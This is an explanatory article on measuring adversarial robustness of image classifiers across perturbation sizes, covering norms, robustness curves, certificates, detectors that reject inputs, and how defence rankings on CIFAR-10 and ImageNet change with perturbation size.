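# Measuring robustness at several perturbation sizes, and what trained detectors guarantee for unperturbed inputs

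## Perturbation size, detectors and promises about unperturbed inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers have studied such changes mostly on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The common benchmarks report a classifier's accuracy under attack at one perturbation size, but accuracy at other sizes can be quite different. Some defences also resist attacks by refusing to label inputs that look suspicious, and they may then refuse ordinary inputs too. Both issues apply to unperturbed inputs, which have perturbation size zero and which the model should handle correctly.

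The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed the colour values by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

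To build the pattern they worked out, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss $J$ (the quantity that training drives down), and then moved the value by a fixed amount ε in that direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's parameters. Such a small step can do so much damage because an image has many values. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the same method changes each input by only $\varepsilon$ but shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs.

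### Norms, and what 8/255 means

The perturbation size ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. A norm combines the changes to an image's thousands of values into one number that can be compared with ε. Four norms are in common use, and a change that is large under one can be small under another. The table applies them to two changes to an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values, scaled from 0 to 1.

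| Norm | What it measures | Every value moves by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of altered values | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any value | 0.031 | 1 |

Under ℓ∞, the faint change to the whole picture is about thirty times smaller than the single saturated dot, but under ℓ0 it is three thousand times larger. An ε is therefore meaningless unless its norm is given. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that, at equal ε, the ℓ∞ limit allows every change that the ℓ2 limit allows, and the ℓ2 limit allows every change that the ℓ1 limit allows, so a model that withstands every ℓ∞ change of size ε also withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes of that size. This is of limited use in practice, because an ℓ1 limit of 8/255 allows only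 eight brightness levels of change in total across the entire image, which is smaller than anyone would test. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model trained against dense changes can be much weaker against sparse ones (a few values altered a lot) at the larger sizes that matter for sparse changes.

The fraction 8/255 comes from the way computers store images. An 8-bit colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings it into the range from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each colour value by up to eight levels, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the customary sizes for CIFAR-10, and 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, a collection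 of handwritten digits. They knew of no published reason for these choices.

Limits of this kind poorly describe real attackers, who can rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but still defend using such limits, arguing that they are precise enough to test against and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

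### The robustness curve

The standard error of a classifier is the share of unperturbed inputs that it fails to label correctly. Its robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε.

Suppose a test set holds five images. The classifier already gets the first one wrong. For the others, the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label has ℓ∞ size 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% at size zero, 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, and it reaches zero at 12/255. Plotting these shares against ε gives the robustness curve. In the notation of Scionis and colleagues, where $\delta^\star(x)$ is the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel $x$ and $|D|$ is the number of inputs in the test set $D$, the curve is

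$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{I}\big[\, \|\delta^\star(x)\|_p > \varepsilon \,\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $p$ names the norm.

At ε = 0, the curve equals accuracy on unperturbed inputs, which is one minus the standard error, because an input that the classifier mislabels without any attack needs a perturbation of size zero and so drops out of the sum. As ε grows, the curve can only fall or stay level, since an attacker who may make changes of up to 8/255 may also make every change that a limit of 4/255 allows. How fast it falls differs from model to model, and the curves of two models can cross.

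Some authors, including Göpfert and colleagues, plot robust error instead, so their curves start at the standard error and rise. Göpfert and colleagues also define a variant, the margin curve, which counts an input whenever a perturbation changes the model's output, whether or not the original output was correct. The margin curve starts at zero for every classifier, however inaccurate, so it measures stability but not correctness. The same distinction applies to the detectors discussed below.

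### Attacks estimate from above, certificates from below

Nobody can determine $\delta^\star(x)$ directly from a large network, so researchers usually use an attack, which searches for a small perturbation that makes the model give a wrong label. Any such perturbation it finds is a real failure, but the search may have missed a smaller one. The distance an attack returns is therefore at least as large as the true one, and a curve drawn from such distances lies on or above the true curve. High measured accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

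For this reason Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the whole defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their makers tuned them against older defences. A new defence may, for example, make the network's gradients useless for finding harmful perturbations without removing any of those perturbations. Carlini and colleagues also recommend extending the curve to larger perturbation sizes until the attack succeeds on every input. At a large enough size an attacker can replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails there is broken.

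A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to size ε can cause a stated failure on a given input. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that, for a classifier that gives each label a score, the proof must show that the correct label's score stays above every other score throughout the permitted region. Finding the exact smallest gap between the correct label's score and the others is NP-hard, and in practice the computing time of known exact methods can grow very rapidly as networks get larger. Most verifiers (the programs that search for certificates) therefore rely at least partly on a guaranteed underestimate of the gap. If the underestimate is positive, the input is certified. Otherwise, the input may be vulnerable, or the estimate may be too crude.

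Verified error is the share of inputs that the verifier could not certify. It includes robust inputs that the verifier failed to certify as well as vulnerable ones, so it can overstate how many inputs are vulnerable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) reports that one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had a verified error of 61.45% with a simple verifier and 57.55% with a tighter one, so 3.9 points of the first figure were due to the simple verifier.

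A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and this interval can be wide. Figures from different models don't provide such bounds. For CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, compared a certified accuracy of 39% with an accuracy under attack of about 79%, the best he knew of at the time without extra training data. These figures come from two networks trained differently, so the forty-point gap reflects both the weakness of proofs and the accuracy lost by training a network whose robustness can be proved.

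A certificate also applies only around the input for which the verifier computed it. In a labelled test set, that input is unperturbed and its correct label is known. In deployment, an attacker may already have perturbed the input, and a proof that the predicted label stays constant nearby does not show whether this has happened. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes this its central criticism of how researchers present certificates.

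### Rejecting instead of labelling

A detector determines whether the model labels an input or rejects it. It can be a separate test that runs alongside an already trained classifier, or an extra output of the classifier, called an abstain class, that means "rejected". The symbol ⊥ stands for rejection in both cases.

With a detector, each input has four possible outcomes instead of two. The model can label the input correctly, label it incorrectly, reject it after an attacker has altered it (a justified rejection), or reject it when it is unperturbed (a false rejection). False rejections count towards the standard error because the input did not get its correct label. If a model labels 90 of 100 unperturbed inputs correctly, mislabels 4 and rejects 6, its standard error is 10%.

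Certificates can serve as detectors, but they also reject some unperturbed inputs. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, describe a test that flags every adversarial example in the test set. Suppose the model tries to certify each input at size ε and rejects it when the proof fails. A successful adversarial input always lies within distance ε of the original, which the model labels differently, so no proof of a constant label can exist around it. But the proof also fails for unperturbed inputs near a boundary between labels, and for others where the verifier is too crude to prove that the label is constant.

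Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, argue that some loss of performance on unperturbed inputs is unavoidable. For two-class problems, they prove a trade-off between this performance and robustness, whatever method picks the region in which the classifier abstains. For more than two classes, their evidence comes from numerical experiments on MNIST.

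Robust error now needs a new definition, and the literature offers more than one. The strict count, which Tramèr uses, treats an input as safe only if the model labels the unperturbed version correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every perturbed version:

$$R_{\text{strict}}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[\, f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

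The loose count drops the first condition. An input is safe if every version of it, the unperturbed one included, gets the correct label or a rejection:

$$R_{\text{loose}}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[\, f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

A model that rejects every input never gives a wrong label, so its loose robust error is 0% at every perturbation size, while its strict robust error is 100%. Rejecting only some inputs has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 unperturbed inputs correctly, mislabels 10 and rejects 40, and an attacker can force a wrong label on 15 of the 50 but on none of the 40. The loose robust error is 25% and the strict one is 65%. The standard error is 50% because it counts rejections as errors, so by the loose measure the model appears to do better under attack than with no attack.

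The strict count cannot produce that result, because it already includes every unperturbed input that does not receive its correct label. Many papers on detectors report neither count, and instead give the rates of missed attacks and false rejections. Tramèr adds these to the ordinary error on unperturbed inputs to get an upper bound on the strict robust error. For one CIFAR-10 detector, tested at an ℓ2 size of 4, the sum is 44%, made up of 19% missed attacks, 20% false rejections and 5% ordinary error. The sum may be too high, because it may count some inputs twice. It may also be too low if the attack behind the 19% was weak, since an attack on a detector must both change the label and get past the rejection test. This attack was adaptive, but Tramèr still thought it highly unlikely to approximate the worst case.

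### Three promises about an input nobody touched

A claim that a defence with a detector "preserves accuracy" may refer to any of three separate promises about an unperturbed input.

One promise is that if the model accepts an unperturbed input, it gives the same label as the original, undefended classifier. This always holds when a detector is added beside an unchanged classifier, because the classifier's labels stay the same. The label may still be wrong if the original classifier was wrong, and the input may get no label because the detector rejects it.

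Another promise is that the defence accepts unperturbed inputs at a stated rate, say 95%. This rate is an average over data of a certain kind, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular input will be accepted. The rate usually depends on a threshold that the designer sets, so Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls as the detector becomes stricter.

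The remaining promise is that a certificate at size ε also proves that the model labels the unperturbed input correctly. This always holds for an ordinary classifier, because the certificate covers every $x'$ within distance ε of $x$, including $x$ itself. The verified error can therefore never fall below the standard error. With a detector, a certificate for the loose count proves only that the output at $x$ is either the correct label or a rejection. On a labelled test set, the evaluator can restore the promise with very little computation by running the model once on $x$ and checking that the output equals $y$, but the count has to include that check.

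When a model can reject inputs, none of the three promises implies the others. A model that rejects every input still obtains a loose certificate for each one at every perturbation size. The cases below test each defence against all three promises.

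## Why two models can change order as perturbations grow

Suppose we test two classifiers, A and B, on the same ten images. Each mislabels two of them without any perturbation. For A, a perturbation of 5/255 is enough to cause a wrong label on any of the other eight. For B, 2/255 is enough on four of the other eight, and the remaining four need 12/255.

At 1/255 both models score 80%. At 4/255 A still scores 80%, but B scores only 40%. At 8/255 A scores 0% and B still scores 40%. A would rank higher in a test at 4/255 alone, and B would rank higher in a test at 8/255 alone, though both measurements would be correct. The ranking also depends on which average is used. If the two mislabelled images count as distance zero, the median distance to a wrong label is 5/255 for A and 2/255 for B, but the mean is 4/255 for A and 5.6/255 for B.

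Göpfert and colleagues proposed robustness curves because they considered both the perturbation size and the norm "somewhat arbitrary choices". Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at a single perturbation size, five at two or more, and five across the whole range. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and produces a certified distance for each input anyway. Testing one size can miss a change in order like the one between A and B, which happens within the customary range for CIFAR-10. The count is now six years old, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes robustness curves as often used.

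### Where a crossing comes from

One of the examples Göpfert and colleagues plotted shows the mechanism. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

A classifier that looks only at the strong feature has accuracy $p$. It keeps that accuracy under every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, because the attacker has to push the feature from one side of zero to the other. A second classifier averages the weak features and takes the sign. With many features the noise largely cancels, so this classifier can be almost perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by ε also shifts their average by ε, and the accuracy becomes

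$$\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \Phi\big(\sqrt{d}\,(\eta - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ε = η the averaging classifier does no better than a coin toss. At ε = 2η, one that started at 99% is down to 1%. If $p$ is 90%, the averaging classifier wins at size zero and has lost its lead before ε reaches η.

Two classifiers' robust-error curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first has lower robust error at every size on one list and the second has lower robust error at every size on the other. Both classifiers are perfect on unperturbed inputs. The proof puts one class to the left of −d on a number line and the other to the right of d, for some distance d, with nothing in between. One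 classifier has its threshold at −d and the other at d. Only points of the left class lie near −d, and only points of the right class lie near d, so the distances that determine one curve can be chosen without affecting the other.

### Crossings in trained networks

The theorem uses specially constructed data. Risse and colleagues compared five small convolutional networks with the same architecture on real data, the CIFAR-10 test set, under ℓ∞ perturbations. The table shows robust accuracies calculated from their robust errors.

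| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Wong and Kolter's robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training uses an attack to perturb images and trains the network to label them correctly. Wong and Kolter's method minimises a provable upper bound on the loss under attack. Margin regularisation pushes the boundaries between labels away from the training images.

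Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. The drop to fourth deserves little weight, because margin regularisation for several norms leads it by only one percentage point. The reversal against Wong and Kolter's method is much clearer, since adversarial training goes from five points ahead to nineteen behind. These accuracies are upper estimates because they come from one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient while staying within the perturbation limit. To undo the reversal at 8/255, a better attack would have to lower the accuracy of the Wong and Kolter network by nineteen points more than that of the adversarially trained one.

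Crossings can also appear or disappear when the norm changes. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the ℓp distance from an input $x$ to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Changing the norm changes only the denominator, which is the same for every input, so the curve stretches sideways but keeps its shape. The amount of stretching depends on the weights, so the curves of two classifiers stretch by different amounts and may cross in ℓ2 without crossing in ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues found a related reversal between two CIFAR-10 networks. The network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.1 did worse against those perturbations than the network trained for several norms, but did better against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2/255.

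Better-known defences also change order. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested eight CIFAR-10 models, including a standard adversarially trained network and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its perturbed version. Both networks were trained to resist perturbations of up to 8/255. On unperturbed images, the standard network was more accurate, at 87.3% against 84.9% for TRADES. At 8/255, under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255), but the standard network led again at 0.15 (about 38/255).

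Dong and colleagues also found that the order can depend on the attack, even at a fixed perturbation size. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network and an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions both scored 56.0% under the one-step attack from the panda example. Under the repeated-step attack, the adversarially trained network scored 48.3% and the ensemble 12.2%. Such a change in order is a measurement error. Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation, so the ensemble's robust accuracy was well below 56% all along. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same problem for pretrained vision encoders, whose ranking under a brief attack may change under a stronger one. A crossing between two measured curves is therefore informative only if the attack was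 strong against both models.

Training for larger perturbations can itself cause two models to change order. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, report that ordinary adversarial training fails at large sizes when it starts from random weights. They started instead from a CIFAR-10 network already trained at 8/255 and continued for five passes through the data at a larger size. The baseline network scored 87% on unperturbed images, then 53%, 18% and 1% at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. After further training at 32/255, the figures were 33%, 28%, 24% and 16%. The new network was more accurate than the baseline from 16/255 onwards, but it mislabelled two thirds of unperturbed images. Further training at 16/255 reduced accuracy on unperturbed images less, to 75%, and gave 56%, 32% and 10% under attack, ahead of the baseline at every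 nonzero size tested. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that robustness at one perturbation size does not carry over to others.

A curve can also show signs that a method has been tuned to the size used for testing. Risse and colleagues examined two networks that other researchers had trained for an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They found that the curve for each network bends at about that size. They suggest that training may have moved the boundaries just past the tested threshold, which improves the score without doing much for robustness in general. The bend is only a possible sign of this, but a single measurement at 0.1 could not have shown it.

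### A threshold has to fit the data

Since curves cross, someone choosing a model has to decide which perturbation sizes matter. Risse and colleagues argue that this depends on the data. Robustness is desirable because a small change should not alter the correct label, so they measured the distances between images with different correct labels. In their MNIST sample, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two different digits was 0.88, so turning one into the other requires changing at least one pixel almost from black to white or from white to black. Among German traffic signs, the smallest distance was 0.07. Robustness at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable demand for MNIST but an impossible one for traffic signs.

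For CIFAR-10 they put the point at which any classifier must trade accuracy for robustness at about 0.25, where an attacker can turn one image into an image of another class, but the conflict begins at half the distance between the classes. The image halfway between a cat and a dog is within reach of both, and since a classifier can give it only one label, it must fail on the cat or the dog. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, build this factor of two into their definition of separated classes. The table gives their distances for the first three datasets and Risse and colleagues' distance for traffic signs. Yang and colleagues measured smaller distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 than Risse and colleagues did, possibly because Risse and colleagues used samples of 10,000 images and larger collections can contain closer pairs.

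| Data | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Half of it | Sizes used in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 2/255 to 8/255 |
| SVHN (house numbers), without three faulty images | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 8/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) | 4/255 |

Yang and colleagues also prove the converse. If every two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels all of them correctly under every perturbation smaller than $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest image. A perturbed image stays within $r$ of the original, so it is more than $r$ away from every image of another class. The proof doesn't show how to train a network that behaves this way on new images. But CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart for the result to apply, so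 the steep losses in CIFAR-10 curves below 8/255 come from the way people train networks.

The reversals between 1/255 and 8/255 occur well inside the range where a perfect classifier could exist. The return of the standard network at 0.15 and Shaeiri's result at 32/255 (0.125) lie beyond that range, which ends at 0.106. Only the closest pairs of images conflict at those sizes, so the results are still somewhat informative, but failures are harder to attribute to the model. Images also become unreadable before they turn into images of another class. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, whereas people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3.

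The distances between classes limit how large a perturbation can sensibly be, but they don't determine which size below that limit to use. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tried to use them to choose the perturbation size for training. The size that gave the best overall accuracy was less than a fifth of the size based on class separation for CIFAR-10, and about twice that size for a two-dimensional toy problem.

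### Large perturbations as a check on the attack

Perturbations too large to test a model fairly are still useful for testing the attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. The model assigns that grey image one label, so it can be right only for images whose correct label matches. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at 0.5 is therefore at most 10%, and a higher measured accuracy means the attack missed some adversarial examples.

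Once the perturbation limit is large enough for the attacker to replace the whole image, accuracy must fall to zero unless the model gives every input the same label. If measured accuracy stays high at that limit, or rises anywhere as the limit grows, the attack probably failed. MNIST results can also be checked against the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label. That distance is less than 9, so a claim of larger median robustness can't be right.

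Shaeiri and colleagues ran into this problem with an MNIST model they had trained for a perturbation size of 0.5. Under the attack used in training, it scored 80% at that size, which is above the known ceiling for any model. If that ceiling were not known, the score could have been mistaken for strong robustness. The same attack with 1,000 smaller steps reduced accuracy to 30%. A version that followed the actual gradient instead of only its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%, which is still above the ceiling, so even this attack missed some harmful perturbations. Their model for size 0.4 showed no comparable drop under the stronger attacks.

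The check can only show that an attack is weak, because an attack that brings accuracy to zero at a huge size may still miss most of the harmful perturbations at 8/255. A detector weakens the check further, because the model can reject the grey image, which the strict count does not treat as an error. The argument at unlimited size still applies if the model accepts at least one image under each of two labels, because the attacker can then always swap in an accepted image with a wrong label.

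### The case for one agreed size

The main argument for using a single perturbation size is that it makes results comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks defences at fixed perturbation sizes of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It tests defences at these sizes with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Fixing the size in advance stops developers from reporting only the size at which their own model looks best. Fixing three or four sizes in advance would also prevent this, and would be harder to tune for.

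Measuring robustness at several sizes can also take more computation, because an attack that works at one given size has to run again for each additional size. Risse and colleagues concede that curves for the best models on large datasets require a great deal of computation. This is less of a problem for attacks that search for the smallest harmful perturbation, since one run gives the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues base their 2026 evaluation on such attacks.

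The argument from a known threat holds best for checking a stated claim. If a developer claims robustness up to 8/255, a successful attack at 16/255 does not refute the claim, and Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within a defence's stated limits. Croce and colleagues use limits from the literature that should leave the correct label unchanged, and they count overly large perturbations among an earlier benchmark's faults. But someone choosing a model for use seldom knows how large an attacker's changes will be, and a ranking at 8/255 does not show whether the top model is also better at 2/255 or on unperturbed images.

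Researchers also disagree about whether 8/255 is the right standard size. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at this size are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors find almost all of them. The attack was not set up to evade detection, so this result is more a criticism of the benchmark than evidence for the detectors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, rejected AutoAttack for its main test because nearly all models without robust training fell below 10% accuracy. A test that severe can rank specially trained defences but can hardly distinguish ordinary models, which are better compared at smaller perturbation sizes.

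## Thirty defences compared across perturbation sizes in 2026

The reversals described above come mostly from small or older networks. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a larger comparison with stronger attacks. They estimated the whole robustness curve of thirty published defences, twenty for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, under each of the four norms. Many defences changed rank as the perturbation size grew. But for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the most widely used setting, testing at 8/255 alone gave nearly the same ranking as the whole curve.

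### Searching for the smallest successful change

An attack with a fixed limit only shows whether it found a harmful perturbation within that limit. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that produces any wrong label:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's score for label $c$, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image with $d$ colour values.

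The researchers adapted one of the study's attacks from a component of AutoAttack. The attack first estimates the distance to the nearest boundary between labels by treating the network as linear. It then takes gradient steps while staying within that distance of the original image. When a step produces a wrong label, the attack tightens the limit towards the smallest successful change found so far, and when a step fails, it loosens the limit. These adjustments shrink during the run, so the search settles close to the boundary.

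The result is one distance per image. Sorting these distances from smallest to largest gives the whole curve. The researchers used 1,000 images for each model and norm, so the curve drops by 0.1 percentage points at each distance.

No single attack finds the smallest change for every image, so Scionis and colleagues started with a pool of seven. They also restarted attacks from random points and aimed some runs at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change from any attack. Running the whole pool takes a lot of compute, so they built smaller ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the attacks by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever one lowered the curves most per extra query. They used 17 of the models for this selection and kept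 the other 13 for testing.

### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of a gradient attack that sets its own step size, each with a different loss. The third looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth changes random square patches without using gradients. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the later attacks skip it, so the number of queries depends on the model. It ranged from under 200 per image for models with almost no robustness to 7,566 for the most robust one.

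The table gives the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the customary size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

The whole-curve comparison may slightly favour the new ensembles. AutoAttack gives no distances, so the researchers ran it at ten sizes per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve flattens out as it falls, these lines lie above it, which would make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

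The ensembles improved on AutoAttack most under ℓ2. For one ImageNet network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3% at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 3, and the ensemble lowered this to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. Its largest advantage on a held-out model was 0.9 points, so the new curves are close to the best available estimates but can still be a little too high.

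### How far the ranks move

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes to see how much the ranking depends on size. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across these sizes. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

A move of five places in the ranking can reflect a small difference in score. At the usual ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 networks in ninth to fourteenth place scored between 65.8% and 62.2%, a range of 3.6 points. Some of that range is measurement error. The 12,000-query ensemble lowered AutoAttack's figure for one of these networks by 1.5 points, and a sample of 1,000 images leaves an uncertainty of about three points in each score. The difference between two models tested on the same images is less uncertain.

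The researchers also plotted two pairs of defences that change order only beyond the customary perturbation size. In the ImageNet pair, one network leads by 54.1% to 45.3% at an ℓ∞ size of 4/255 but falls behind at larger sizes. They describe this as the only such case they observed under ℓ∞, although the study's summary scores suggest there are more. If it is the only one, there is little evidence that ℓ∞ rankings at the customary size mislead people who care about larger perturbations.

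### Reducing a curve to one number

A natural way to rank whole curves is by the area beneath them. If the range of sizes extends far enough for every image to fail, the area equals the mean distance to a wrong label:

$$\text{area}(f) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d_f(x)$$

In this formula, $d_f(x)$ is the smallest successful change found for image $x$ on model $f$, and it is zero if the model mislabels the unperturbed image.

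Scionis and colleagues divide this area by that of an imaginary model, the defence frontier, which does as well on each image as the best real model in the pool. They call the result the Defense Optimality Index:

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area}(f)}{\text{area}(\text{frontier})}, \qquad d_{\text{frontier}}(x) = \max_{g} d_g(x)$$

A score of 100% would mean that no other model in the pool withstood a larger change on any image. The scores depend on the pool, since adding a stronger defence raises the frontier and lowers every other model's score. The existing models keep their order because they all have the same denominator.

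In the ten-image example from the previous section, the areas are therefore 4.0/255 for A and 5.6/255 for B. If both models mislabel the same two images, the frontier has distance 5/255 on four of the others and 12/255 on the remaining four, which gives it an area of 6.8/255. The index is then 59% for A and 82% for B. B scores much higher, even though A is twice as accurate at 4/255, because B's four very robust images compensate for the four that fail at 2/255. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area hides such differences, and they advise considering which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

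Still, the areas can reveal crossings that the researchers did not plot. The table compares each network's rank at the customary perturbation size with its rank by area, both measured with the 12,000-query ensemble. Each network goes by its lead developer's surname.

| Network | Test | Accuracy at the customary size | Place | Index | Place by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 62.2% | 14th | 73.9% | 3rd |
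| Gowal | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 3rd | 87.7% | 1st |
| Engstrom | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 51.5% | 10th | 62.5% | 11th |
| Addepalli | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 51.2% | 11th | 69.3% | 10th |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 54.1% | 1st | 75.0% | 4th |

The Engstrom and Addepalli networks are almost tied at 8/255, and their order reverses under AutoAttack, with a gap of 0.1 points. The Engstrom network is more accurate on unperturbed images, at 87.0% against 80.2% according to RobustBench. Addepalli's method is designed for large perturbations, and the larger area under its curve suggests that its network leads beyond 8/255. The curves therefore seem to cross very near 8/255, the standard test size.

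The Gowal network scores slightly lower than two others at 8/255, and RobustBench lists it as less accurate than both on unperturbed images. The area under its curve can be larger than theirs only if the curve is higher at some other perturbation size, most plausibly beyond 8/255. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ImageNet pair is the only ℓ∞ case.

A single size can also give nearly the same ranking as area. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, no network's rank by area differs from its rank at 8/255 by more than two places. The ℓ2 ranking is less stable, partly because only four of the twenty CIFAR-10 networks were trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Those four keep the same order by area as at size 0.5, except for two that were 0.1 points apart. Large shifts seem most likely when a ranking mixes models built for different kinds of attack. But all ten ImageNet networks had ℓ∞ training, and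 the leader at 4/255 still drops to fourth place by area.

### The choices behind a single score

The area also depends on the largest perturbation size measured. If we measure A and B only up to 6/255, A has the larger area, 4.0/255 against 3.2/255. Up to 8/255, both areas are 4.0/255, and with any higher limit B's is larger.

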